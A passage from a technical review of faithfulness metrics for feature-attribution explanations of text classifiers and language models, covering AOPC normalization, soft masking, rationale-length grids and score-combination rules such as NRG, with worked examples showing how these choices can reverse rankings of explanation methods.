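A more independent test used planted evidence. Zhou and Shah replaced the labels in the training data with random ones, then altered the texts so that certain words revealed the new label. A classifier trained on these texts has to use the planted words to do well. They measured what share of those words each explanation put at the top:

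| Planted evidence | Searched ordering | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word added, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Sentence added, one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Sentence added, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Common words replaced, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Common words replaced, one class only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The searched ordering did best when only one class contained an added sentence. Deleting that sentence makes the text look like the other class, which raises the comprehensiveness score. When both classes contained planted evidence, deletion didn't produce a normal text of the other class, and LIME or SHAP sometimes found more of the planted words. So the ordering with the best score is often a good explanation, but not reliably the best one.

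This matters less for NAOPC than for a method that presents the searched ordering to users. The upper limit is, by definition, the highest score the metric can reach. A normalized comprehensiveness of 1 means only that no other ordering would score higher on this test, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that a method has missed a fifth of the classifier's reasoning.

### Do the limits make classifiers comparable?

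Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning conferences and journals that compare AOPC scores across models, often to argue that a new training method makes explanations more faithful. They think these comparisons may be misleading, but they didn't recalculate the studies' results, so it is unknown how many conclusions would change.

Normalization also doesn't address an older objection. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) argue against comparing classifiers by masking words at all, because each classifier reacts differently to the unfamiliar texts. They compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that were almost equally good at detecting toxic Wikipedia comments (F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7). For 86% of the comments, masking words in order of importance never changed RoBERTa's decision, compared with 9% for BERT. Most comments in the dataset aren't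 toxic, so it may even be a strength that masking words doesn't make RoBERTa call them toxic.

NAOPC would rescale each classifier's scores to its own range, so an insensitive classifier would no longer get low scores for every explanation. But the ends of that range would still depend on how the classifier reacts to masked texts. In one example from Crothers and colleagues, masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered a classifier's probability of "positive" from 99% to 72%. Masking two more words, "The" and "and", raised it to 95%. An ordering can therefore score well or badly because of how the classifier happens to treat a row of mask tokens.

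Much like Hase and colleagues, Madsen and colleagues address this problem during training, but they mask anywhere from 0% to 100% of the words in half of the training examples. Random and searched orderings then test the classifier on kinds of input it was trained on. This method requires retraining, so it can't provide limits for a classifier that is already deployed.

More recent papers differ in their reference points. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, reports AOPC relative to random and shows that one type of heatmap, averaged over many recordings, is barely better than chance. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, reports AOPC over the removal of all features. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* averages the fall in the answer's log-probability over one to five tokens, or 1% to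 5% of longer texts. Its formulas contain no best or worst limits, which would be especially useful there because a fall in log-probability has no fixed maximum. A drop in probability from 0.90 to 0.09 counts as 2.3, and a drop from 0.90 to 0.0009 counts as 6.9.

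## Can soft masking remove the choice of rationale length?

Soft masking removes the need to list rationale lengths, but the amount of text that remains still depends on how large the importance scores are. It randomly blanks out parts of every token's embedding instead of deleting the top-ranked tokens, and each token's score determines how much of it is kept. A method can therefore get better results simply by giving every token a higher score.

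### How soft masking works

Zhao and Aletras proposed soft masking so that the size of each importance score would matter, not just which tokens reach the rationale. It works on the embedding of each token, the list of numbers that represents it inside the classifier:

1. Start with an importance score between 0 and 1 for each token.
2. For sufficiency, keep each number in the token's embedding with a probability equal to that score, and set the others to zero.
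3. For comprehensiveness, do the reverse, setting each number to zero with a probability equal to the score.
4. Run the classifier on both altered inputs and divide the falls in probability by the null difference, D, as in NormComp and NormSuff.

The results are Soft-NC, for comprehensiveness, and Soft-NS, for sufficiency:

Soft-NC = max(0, p(x) − p(x with important parts removed)) / D

Soft-NS = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(x with important parts kept)) / D

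The standard BERT model represents each token with 768 numbers. A token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 691 of them in the sufficiency test and about 77 in the comprehensiveness test.

Zhao and Aletras expect partly masked inputs to resemble a classifier's training data more than texts with whole words missing do. They describe soft masking as a special case of dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. But BERT's usual dropout rate is 10%, whereas the sufficiency test zeroes 90% of the embedding of a token with a score of 0.1. An embedding that is mostly zeros may be as unlike the training data as a missing word.

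### Diagnosticity and ties

Zhao and Aletras compared the soft scores with the ordinary ones, averaged over ERASER's five lengths. The table shows diagnosticity, the share of comparisons in which each attribution method outscored random importance scores:

| Attribution method | NormComp | Soft-NC | NormSuff | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.404 | 0.525 | 0.400 | 0.479 |
| Scaled attention | 0.405 | 0.514 | 0.383 | 0.480 |
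| Input × gradient | 0.358 | 0.526 | 0.300 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.428 | 0.516 | 0.368 | 0.467 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.372 | 0.561 | 0.294 | 0.441 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Both soft scores have higher averages, and the differences are statistically significant, with two exceptions across the four datasets. In the results table, these are Soft-NS on AG News and Soft-NC on MultiRC, but the paper's text swaps the two metrics.

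Most of these values are below 0.5, but they may not be worse than chance, because a tie counts as a failure. If a share t of the comparisons are ties and each side wins half of the rest, diagnosticity is (1 − t)/2. With 21% ties, that gives 0.395, almost exactly NormComp's average of 0.394. With no ties, an average of 0.394 would mean that random scores won 61% of the time. Telling these two cases apart requires the number of ties.

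The improvement is ambiguous for the same reason. If soft masking eliminated all the ties, an uninformative metric's win rate would rise from 0.395 to 0.5, even though the metric would be no better at identifying good explanations. The random masks also add noise, which pulls the win rate towards 0.5.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) introduced diagnosticity and reported much higher values for the ordinary scores. With BERT classifiers, comprehensiveness averaged 76.7% and sufficiency 73.6%, using the same five lengths as Zhao and Aletras. On SST, one of two datasets the studies share, comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 75.4%, compared with 40.9% for NormComp in Zhao and Aletras. Chan and colleagues probably had fewer ties because they didn't set negative falls to zero. But they also tested a partly different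 set of attribution methods, including LIME, so ties may not explain the whole gap.

Their study also includes an extreme case of ties. One metric gives an explanation a 1 if deleting its top token changes the predicted class and a 0 otherwise. Such changes are rare, so up to 86% of explanations got the same score, and the metric's diagnosticity was only 8% with BERT. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested metrics for explanations written in sentences and also found continuous scores more diagnostic than binary ones.

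DeepLIFT has the highest diagnosticity of the five methods by Soft-NC, but the second lowest by NormComp. Zhao and Aletras present this as a disagreement about which method is most faithful. In their per-dataset results, DeepLIFT's lead comes entirely from SST, where it scores 0.562 and the other four methods score between 0.394 and 0.407. On the other three datasets, its score is within the range of the other methods' scores.

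The soft results also vary little between attribution methods on some datasets. On AG News, Soft-NC ranges from 0.640 to 0.658, while NormComp ranges from 0.314 to 0.512. Zhao and Aletras see the lower variance as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that most of the comparisons are determined by something the five methods share, such as how their scores are distributed compared with random ones.

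### Text generation

For models that generate text, Zhao and Shan replaced the fall in the chosen token's probability with the Hellinger distance over the whole vocabulary, divided by the distance for an input of zeros. The token's probability often dropped nearly to zero whatever they masked, so the fall couldn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. For longer outputs, they computed the scores at every fifth generated token and averaged them.

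Their formula still masks individual numbers in the embeddings. *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) instead keeps or zeroes each token's whole embedding. A token with a score of 0.9 then has a 90% chance of being kept in the sufficiency test. This makes soft masking much closer to ordinary deletion, except that chance determines which tokens are removed and how many.

Soft-NC can exceed 1 in this version, because a partly masked prompt can change the output more than a prompt of zeros does. If the distances are 0.75 and 0.30 respectively, the score is 2.5. Such values can dominate an average. In Huang and Chan's results for a Llama model, Value Zeroing has a comprehensiveness score of 2.396 on WikiBio, where the model continues a biography, but no more than 0.398 on the other four datasets. Several other methods have scores between 1.4 and 2.5 on BoolQ. Value Zeroing ranks eighth of nine methods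 when scores are averaged over all five datasets, but would rank first if BoolQ were excluded.

### Higher scores keep more words

Huang and Chan's main objection concerns the average importance score, which determines how many words soft masking is expected to keep. For a 100-word text, the sufficiency test keeps an expected 10 words if the scores average 0.1 and 40 if they average 0.4. Soft masking therefore still has a rationale length, the expected number of retained words, but each attribution method now determines its own.

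Suppose a review has four words that add 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 to the predicted probability, so the null difference is 0.80. Method J and method K rank the words in the same, correct order, but K's scores are half as large:

| Method | Scores | Average score | Expected words kept | Soft-NS and Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.68 |
| K | 0.45, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.34 |
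| Random | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| All ones | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.00 |

The last column is an average over many random masks. For J, it is (0.9 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.05)/0.80 = 0.68. Soft-NS and Soft-NC are equal here because each word contributes independently.

Random scores beat K, although K has the right order. The last row is worse, because it holds for any classifier with a positive null difference. If every token has a score of 1, the sufficiency test keeps the whole text and the comprehensiveness test removes all of it, so both results are perfect. Soft masking has thus reintroduced the problem of using the whole text as its own rationale.

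One of Zhao and Aletras's examples may show this effect. Integrated Gradients gave the words of a news article about the American Olympic softball team very similar scores. These word scores got a Soft-NC of 0.997 and a Soft-NS of 0.962, compared with 0.003 and 0.315 for random scores, while the ordinary metrics barely distinguished the two. Zhao and Aletras regard this as an advantage of soft masking, but word scores that are nearly equal and close to 1 would produce the same result whatever the classifier was doing. The size of the word scores can't explain everything, though. Larger scores should help with both metrics, yet on AG News as a whole, the attribution methods usually beat random scores on Soft-NC and usually lost on Soft-NS.

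For IMDb film reviews and a Llama model, Huang and Chan give the expected number of retained words next to the unadjusted Soft-NS:

| Attribution method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

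The two methods that keep the most words have the best scores. One of them is Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. Soft-NC doesn't follow this pattern, since it was 0.013 for Grad-ELLM and between 0.004 and 0.006 for everything else, including random scores.

Attention weights normally add up to one, so they would keep one word on average, however long the text. Huang and Chan describe their scores as raw, but the total of 17 in the attention row means that their attention scores were on some other scale. Anyone who reproduces a Soft-NS score needs to know that scale.

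*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds the two soft scores together for six language models, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the four-word example, larger importance scores raise both parts of the sum. Like Zhao and Shan, *Noiser* reports the logarithm of the ratio of a method's score to the random score. This shows whether a method beat random, but it keeps any advantage from larger importance scores.

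### Fixing the average score

Huang and Chan's solution is to choose a target for the average score, π, and raise every score to the same power, α, so that the average matches it:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens and sᵢ is the score of token i. A power above 1 lowers scores between 0 and 1, and a power below 1 raises them. A simple search finds the right α for each text. The usual masking is then applied with the adjusted scores, which gives π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. π is the expected share of tokens kept in the sufficiency test and removed in the comprehensiveness test.

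Using a single target would amount to fixing the rationale length, so Huang and Chan use 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95. They apply three random masks at each target, plot the results, and summarize each curve by the area under it.

The adjustment can't always reach the target. A score of zero stays zero whatever the power, so if half of a text's tokens score zero, the average can't rise above 0.5. Grad-ELLM sets negative scores to zero, which makes such cases possible.

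### Results for Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan tested the adjusted metrics on three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. These are the average areas under the curves, where higher is better:

| Attribution method | Llama, π-Soft-NS | Llama, π-Soft-NC | Mistral, π-Soft-NS | Mistral, π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |
| Random | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
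| Saliency | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.348 | 0.405 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.339 | 0.906 | 0.335 | 0.399 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 |
| Attention | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.354 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.221 | 0.706 | 0.237 | 0.249 |

Even with equal expected lengths, random scores ranked second on both metrics for Llama and first on π-Soft-NC for Mistral. Differences in expected length therefore can't have been the only reason random scores did well. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral relies more on broad context because of its sliding-window and grouped-query attention, so scattered deletions do more damage. This explanation is doubtful, since Llama 3.1 also uses grouped-query attention.

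The results also differ between versions of the work. In *Grad-ELLM*, random scores ranked second of nine on IMDb with Llama, with 0.557 compared to Grad-ELLM's 0.572. In the version titled *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, they ranked last of nine on the same dataset. Such a large difference is a reason not to rely heavily on either ranking.

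In tests on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, the sufficiency metric (π-Soft-NS) distinguished random scores from the other methods, but the comprehensiveness metric (π-Soft-NC) largely didn't. Random scores had the lowest average π-Soft-NS of eight methods (0.510, with the others between 0.590 and 0.619), but they ranked fifth on π-Soft-NC and second on that metric for BoolQ.

Huang and Chan also repeated the test on the smaller models, reusing the attention weights from the original text for the masked text so that the models couldn't shift their attention to the remaining tokens. Random scores then came last on π-Soft-NS for both models and second to last on π-Soft-NC. This might mean that random masking otherwise does well partly because it disrupts the model's attention.

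Tests that use only the order of the tokens also put random scores at or near the bottom. Huang and Chan added or deleted 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the predicted class changed. Random scores did worst in both tests for Llama. For Mistral, they did worst in the addition test and second worst in the deletion test. ReAGent, the attribution method that Zhao and Shan had found best by the unadjusted soft scores, was barely distinguishable from random in these tests. Zhao and Shan used older GPT and OPT models, so the different results for ReAGent could come from the models instead of the metric.

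### Is the length gone?

The targets from 0.05 to 0.95 are a length grid, and the area under the curve gives them nearly equal weight. The adjustment also introduces a new choice, the formula that changes the scores. The following table applies it to the four-word review. All five sets of scores put the most important word first, and none of them gets the order wrong:

| Scores before the adjustment | π-Soft-NS at π = 0.25 | π-Soft-NS at π = 0.50 |
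|---|---|---|
| J: 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| J squared: 0.81, 0.36, 0.16, 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| K (J halved): 0.45, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| The true contributions: 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Top word only: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | Can't reach the target |

Squaring J's scores doesn't change the result, because the adjustment then uses half the power, but halving them does, even though their order and relative sizes stay the same. Multiplying the scores instead of raising them to a power would treat J and K alike, but it would push J's top score above 1 for any target above about 0.56.

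In this example, a method that reports the exact contribution of every word does worse than J, which exaggerates the contributions, even though Huang and Chan say that their metrics favour scores that are well-calibrated probabilities of importance. When words contribute independently, the best possible scores for a given target are 1 for the top words and 0 for all the others. With those scores, the sufficiency test keeps exactly the top-ranked share π of the words, which is an ordinary top-k rationale.

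## When do these choices reverse a ranking of explanation methods?

A different grid or normalization can reverse the ranking of two attribution methods only if each beats the other at some rationale length or on some text. If one method does at least as well at every length on every text, no average over lengths and texts can rank it lower, as long as the test deletes the same number of tokens for both.

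### The rule for rationale lengths

Every average over a length grid has the same form:

score = Σ wₖ F(k)

F(k) is the fall in probability after deleting the top k tokens, and wₖ is the weight of that length. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. For two methods, A and B, the difference between the scores is:

score(A) − score(B) = Σ wₖ [F_A(k) − F_B(k)]

If A's fall is at least as large as B's at every length, no term in this sum is negative, so B can't rank above A on any grid. If the curves cross, A is better at one length and B at another, so testing at only the first length gives the opposite ranking from testing at only the second. The same argument works for sufficiency, where the lower curve is better.

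The rule also applies to curves averaged over a dataset, as long as every text has the same weight and the same grid. A can then lead on every grid even if B does better on many individual texts. But curves plotted at five points could still cross between those points.

The rule applies to a given set of curves, but the curves change with how tokens are deleted. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings of attribution methods depend heavily on what replaces the removed features, such as noise or inpainting. For this reason, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement to compare explanations of image classifiers on 1,000 images.

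### Methods A and B on different grids

Method A from the second section finds a few important tokens immediately and then improves slowly. Suppose that method B starts badly on the same 100-token text but overtakes A later:

| Tokens deleted | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
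| B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With straight lines between the points, the curves cross at 18 tokens. The ranking then depends on how much weight falls on either side of the crossing:

| Lengths and weights | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% only | 0.45 | 0.25 | A |
| 20% only | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| ERASER's five lengths, plain mean | 0.39 | 0.344 | A |
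| ERASER's five lengths, weighted by width | 0.469 | 0.508 | B |
| 0% to 20%, weighted by width | 0.385 | 0.256 | A |
| 10% to 100% in steps of 10%, plain mean | 0.606 | 0.70 | B |
| Every number of tokens from 1 to 100 | 0.58 | 0.66 | B |

Most of these grids match published ones from the second section. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses a grid that stops at 20% of the context. It hides the selected tokens from the model's attention instead of deleting them. Even with the same five lengths, the ranking reverses depending on whether the average weights them equally or by the gaps between them.

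Both rankings are valid. A is better for showing users the top five words, because deleting B's top five lowers the probability by only 0.10. B is better for finding the half of a text whose deletion lowers the probability most.

Methods A and B are invented, but curves also cross in tests of real models. In Huang and Chan's SST-2 results for Llama, sufficiency tests at 20% and 60% of the words would rank most methods differently against random scores. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that changing the number of top tokens affects some attribution methods more than others. But it measured token-by-token agreement between rationales, so it doesn't show how often comprehensiveness rankings reverse.

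Smoothing a curve before averaging it can also change which method ranks first. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests explanations of a vision-language model by measuring how likely the model is to produce its original reasoning after deletions. It rescales each curve using the scores for the untouched and fully perturbed inputs, then replaces every point on the deletion curve with the lowest value up to that point.

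Suppose one method has falls of 0.50, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.80 at four lengths, and another has 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.80. The second has the higher plain average, 0.54 to 0.48. Replacing each value with the largest fall so far changes the first method's values to 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80, which average 0.58. The second method's values stay the same, so the first now ranks higher. Unlike dividing by the null difference, using the running maximum can reverse a ranking on a single text. It can't reverse the ranking of two curves that never cross, because the higher curve also has the higher running maximum.

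### When methods delete different amounts

A method that does at least as well at every deletion length can still get a lower average if the test deletes more tokens for the other method. Suppose that deleting one, two, three and four tokens from a four-token text lowers the predicted probability by 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80 for the first method, and by 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80 for the second. If the first method gives only two tokens a positive score, ferret discards the other two and averages 0.40 and 0.50 to get 0.45. The second method gives all four tokens a positive score, so ferret averages all four values and gets 0.54.

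Soft masking has the same problem, because methods with higher scores keep more words. Huang and Chan report results for IMDb reviews and a Llama model both before and after equalizing the expected number of words kept. The table gives the soft sufficiency scores from the later version of their work, where higher is better. It omits ReAGent, which has only an adjusted score:

| Attribution method | Unadjusted score | Rank | Adjusted score | Rank |
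|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 1 | 0.590 | 3 |
| Random | 0.132 | 2 | 0.551 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 3 | 0.585 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.087 | 4= | 0.574 | 5 |
| Saliency | 0.087 | 4= | 0.568 | 7 |
| Input × gradient | 0.086 | 6 | 0.570 | 6 |
| Attention | 0.052 | 7 | 0.603 | 1 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.032 | 8 | 0.592 | 2 |

The two lowest-ranked methods move to the top, and random scores drop from second place to last. This is a large reversal on a real model, using the same attribution methods and dataset throughout. But the adjusted scores also average over 19 expected lengths, so the table doesn't separate the effect of equal lengths from the effect of this grid. The adjusted scores are close together, so the exact order of the top four may not mean much.

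### Normalization changes the weight of each text

Dividing by the null difference can't change a ranking on one text, but it can do so on two. Suppose a test at a single rationale length gives methods A and B these falls on two other texts:

| | Null difference | Fall, A | Fall, B | Normalized, A | Normalized, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Text 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
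| Mean | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.475 | 0.7125 |

Method A scores higher than method B on the raw mean (0.31 to 0.29), but B scores higher on the mean of the normalized scores (0.7125 to 0.475). If we divide the mean fall by the mean null difference, A scores higher again (0.69 to 0.64).

Averaging the normalized scores gives text 2 eight times the weight of text 1, so B's 0.06 advantage on text 2 outweighs A's 0.10 advantage on text 1.

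This reversal can occur without a null difference close to zero. With the same four falls, B leads after normalization whenever text 2's null difference is below 0.48. The reversal also depends on the mix of texts. If a dataset contains only copies of these two texts, A leads on the raw mean as long as text 2 makes up less than 62.5% of them. After normalization, A leads only if text 2 makes up less than about 17%, so the two averages rank the methods differently when text 2's share is between those values.

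A is therefore safe from this kind of reversal only if it does at least as well as B on every text. Leading on the average curve isn't enough, because normalization can shift weight to the texts where A does worse. Rescaling by the best and worst orderings also changes the weights of the texts. In Edin and colleagues' experiments, it changed the order of some methods, though much less than the order of classifiers. Changing the temperature can also reverse a ranking by average score, as it did for methods X and Y earlier.

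### Adding the two scores together

Reporting comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately may not produce a clear winner, as with the single tokens and span pairs that Sun and colleagues compared. A researcher who wants an overall winner has to decide how to weight the two metrics.

The simplest way to combine the two scores is to subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness, as Hsia and colleagues do. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, which tracks the classifier's output as the most important features are added back. This difference equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over many explanation lengths, provided that both tests replace removed features in the same way.

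A plain difference weights both metrics equally per unit of probability, but the metric on which the methods differ more will usually determine the ranking. For example, in Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' sum of the two soft scores, a few comprehensiveness values far above 1 can outweigh any difference in sufficiency.

Comparing methods on each metric separately is safer than combining the metrics into a weighted score. If one method is at least as good on both metrics, it ranks at least as high under any nonnegative weights. If each method is better on one metric, the ranking depends on the weights, just as it depends on the grid when two curves cross.

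### Normalized Relative Gain

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, propose rescaling each metric by the best and worst methods in the comparison before averaging. UNIREX trains a classifier and a rationale extractor together, so that the rationales are faithful and also resemble human ones. To summarize the results, they use a score called Normalized Relative Gain, or NRG. For a metric where higher is better, a method with score z gets:

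NRG = (z − min) / (max − min)

For a metric where lower is better, the formula is:

NRG = (max − z) / (max − min)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest scores of any method in the table. The faithfulness NRG averages the values for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues then average this with similar scores for plausibility and task performance.

NRG is similar to NAOPC, but its limits come from the other methods rather than from possible token orderings. Adding or removing one method can therefore reverse the order of two others.

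This happens in their results for film reviews. One version of UNIREX, called AA-F, had a comprehensiveness of 0.505 and a sufficiency of 0.122. A2R, an older system that selects words and then classifies the text from those words alone, had 0.267 and 0.000. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness puts AA-F ahead, by 0.383 to 0.267. Recalculating the faithfulness NRG for different groups of methods gives:

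| Methods in the comparison | Range of comprehensiveness | Range of sufficiency | AA-F | A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.505 | 0.238 | 0.744 | 0.764 |
| The nine not trained on human rationales | 0.505 | 0.219 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| The same nine without L2E | 0.383 | 0.219 | 0.721 | 0.689 |
| Only AA-F and A2R | 0.238 | 0.122 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

L2E trains a language model to imitate an attribution method. Its comprehensiveness on film reviews was 0.000, the lowest of the nine methods. Removing it puts AA-F ahead of A2R, although neither system's own scores change.

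The ranking reverses because NRG divides each lead by the range of that metric, and the ranges depend on which methods are included. AA-F leads by 0.238 on comprehensiveness and A2R leads by 0.122 on sufficiency, so AA-F's lead is 1.95 times as large. AA-F therefore ranks higher only if the comprehensiveness range is less than 1.95 times the sufficiency range. With all 16 methods it is 2.12 times as large, so A2R ranks higher. In the smaller group without L2E it is 1.75 times as large, so AA-F does.

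The result in the last row of the table holds for any two methods that each lead on one metric. Each gets 1 on the metric where it leads and 0 on the other, so they tie at 0.5 regardless of the size of their leads. In a table with more methods, the other methods' scores break the tie.

This case shows how the formula behaves, but not which system is more faithful. The results are averages over only three training runs, and AA-F's comprehensiveness had a standard deviation of 0.134. A2R's sufficiency is zero by design because its classifier never uses the other words. A2R also classified the reviews much less accurately, with an F1 of 79.8 compared to AA-F's 93.3.

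NRG also makes percentage improvements hard to interpret, because adding one very poor method to a table raises the other methods' NRG and shrinks the percentage gaps between them. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues report that their best system beats the strongest baselines by an average of 32.9% in NRG. They use the plain difference for smaller experiments that include only some of the methods, so their paper has two rules for combining the scores.

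Readers who use the detailed tables should also recalculate the scores. For SST, the printed faithfulness NRG of a version called AA-FP is 0.339, but recalculating it from the comprehensiveness of 0.296 and sufficiency of 0.185 gives 0.692. The higher value also matches AA-FP's overall score, so the printed one is probably a copying error.

#### The same classifiers throughout

Zaman and Belinkov provide a cleaner test than the *UNIREX* comparison, whose systems don't all share one classifier. They apply every attribution method to the same six classifiers, which judge whether one sentence follows from another, and average the results on the ERASER grid. Some of the methods score every number in a token's embedding. Zaman and Belinkov combine these into one score per token by taking either the mean or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares).

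These are some of their results for explanations of the predicted class, with NRG calculated over all 13 versions of the methods:

| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference | NRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, L2 | 0.315 | 0.248 | 0.067 | 0.98 |
| Saliency, L2 | 0.316 | 0.264 | 0.052 | 0.89 |
| Activation, mean | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.023 | 0.45 |
| LIME | 0.297 | 0.289 | 0.008 | 0.47 |
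| Activation, L2 | 0.311 | 0.321 | −0.010 | 0.44 |

The plain difference ranks the mean version of Activation, which uses the values inside one of the model's layers, above LIME. NRG reverses this order because the methods vary less on comprehensiveness, which gives that metric more weight in NRG.

The way of combining the embedding scores matters even more, so describing a method only as "Activation" leaves out a choice that can determine its rank. With the mean, Activation is the worst of the 13 on comprehensiveness and second best on sufficiency. Switching to the L2 norm moves it to fourth on comprehensiveness and worst on sufficiency.

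These reversals occur in published scores, but the differences between methods are small, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. A ranking that depends on such small gaps is unreliable whichever formula is used. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that noise from the unnatural altered texts hides any real differences between the methods.

### Methods, classifiers and datasets

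So far, the main question has been which attribution method is better on a given classifier and dataset. Researchers also compare explanations across classifiers, or across datasets for one classifier. More of the choices can change the result in those comparisons.

In the table, "real" means that scores from trained models show a reversal, "constructed" means that a numerical example shows one, and "possible" means that the formula allows one:

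| Choice | Methods on one classifier and dataset | Classifiers | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length grid | Real, against random scores | Constructed | Constructed |
| Zero-token term in sufficiency | No effect on order | Constructed | Possible |
| Mean of scores divided by null differences | Constructed | Real | Real, between classes |
| Mean fall divided by mean null difference | No effect on order | Constructed | Possible |
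| NAOPC | Real, but few changes | Real | Possible |
| Temperature | Constructed | Possible | Possible |
| Rule for combining the two scores | Real | Real | Possible |

The real results for null differences are the ones that Carton and colleagues obtained for human rationales.

#### Classifiers

The curves of methods A and B could also come from one attribution method on two classifiers, and the choice of grid would then determine which classifier looked better explained. Including the zero-token term can also reverse the order of classifiers, although it never changes the order of methods. Suppose two classifiers have five-point sufficiency averages of 0.20 and 0.25, so the first is better. If their null differences are 0.80 and 0.30, including the term changes the averages to 0.30 and 0.26, and the second is better.

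The ratio of means can also reverse a ranking when methods are compared across classifiers, because each classifier has its own null difference. For example, an average fall of 0.40 on one classifier ranks above an average fall of 0.27 on another. If their null differences are 0.80 and 0.30, the normalized scores are 0.50 and 0.90, and the ranking reverses.

Edin and colleagues recommend normalizing even when two classifiers differ only in their random seed, because small differences in the weights can shift the limits on AOPC. They also doubt that counting how many tokens must be removed before the prediction changes would avoid the problem, since a classifier that relies on few words would change its prediction after fewer removals.

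Many papers that compare explanation methods are also comparing classifiers. If each system trains its own classifier, as A2R and UNIREX do, a better score could come from a better ranking of the tokens or from a classifier that reacts more strongly to deletions.

#### Datasets

Differences in text length can reverse a comparison between datasets even when the classifier and attribution method stay the same. Suppose every text contains three decisive words, and the method always ranks them first. In a dataset of 20-word texts, each of the three adds 0.30 to the predicted probability. In a dataset of 200-word texts, each adds 0.25. The average comprehensiveness is:

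| Lengths | 20-word texts | 200-word texts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1, 2 and 3 tokens | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| ERASER's percentages, rounded up | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The method ranks the words perfectly in both datasets, but its explanations score higher on the short texts when the metric uses fixed numbers of tokens. Using percentages instead gives the long texts the higher scores, because the top 5% of a 200-word text already includes all three decisive words.

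Averaging over datasets can also change which attribution method looks best, as it did for Value Zeroing when the average included BoolQ.
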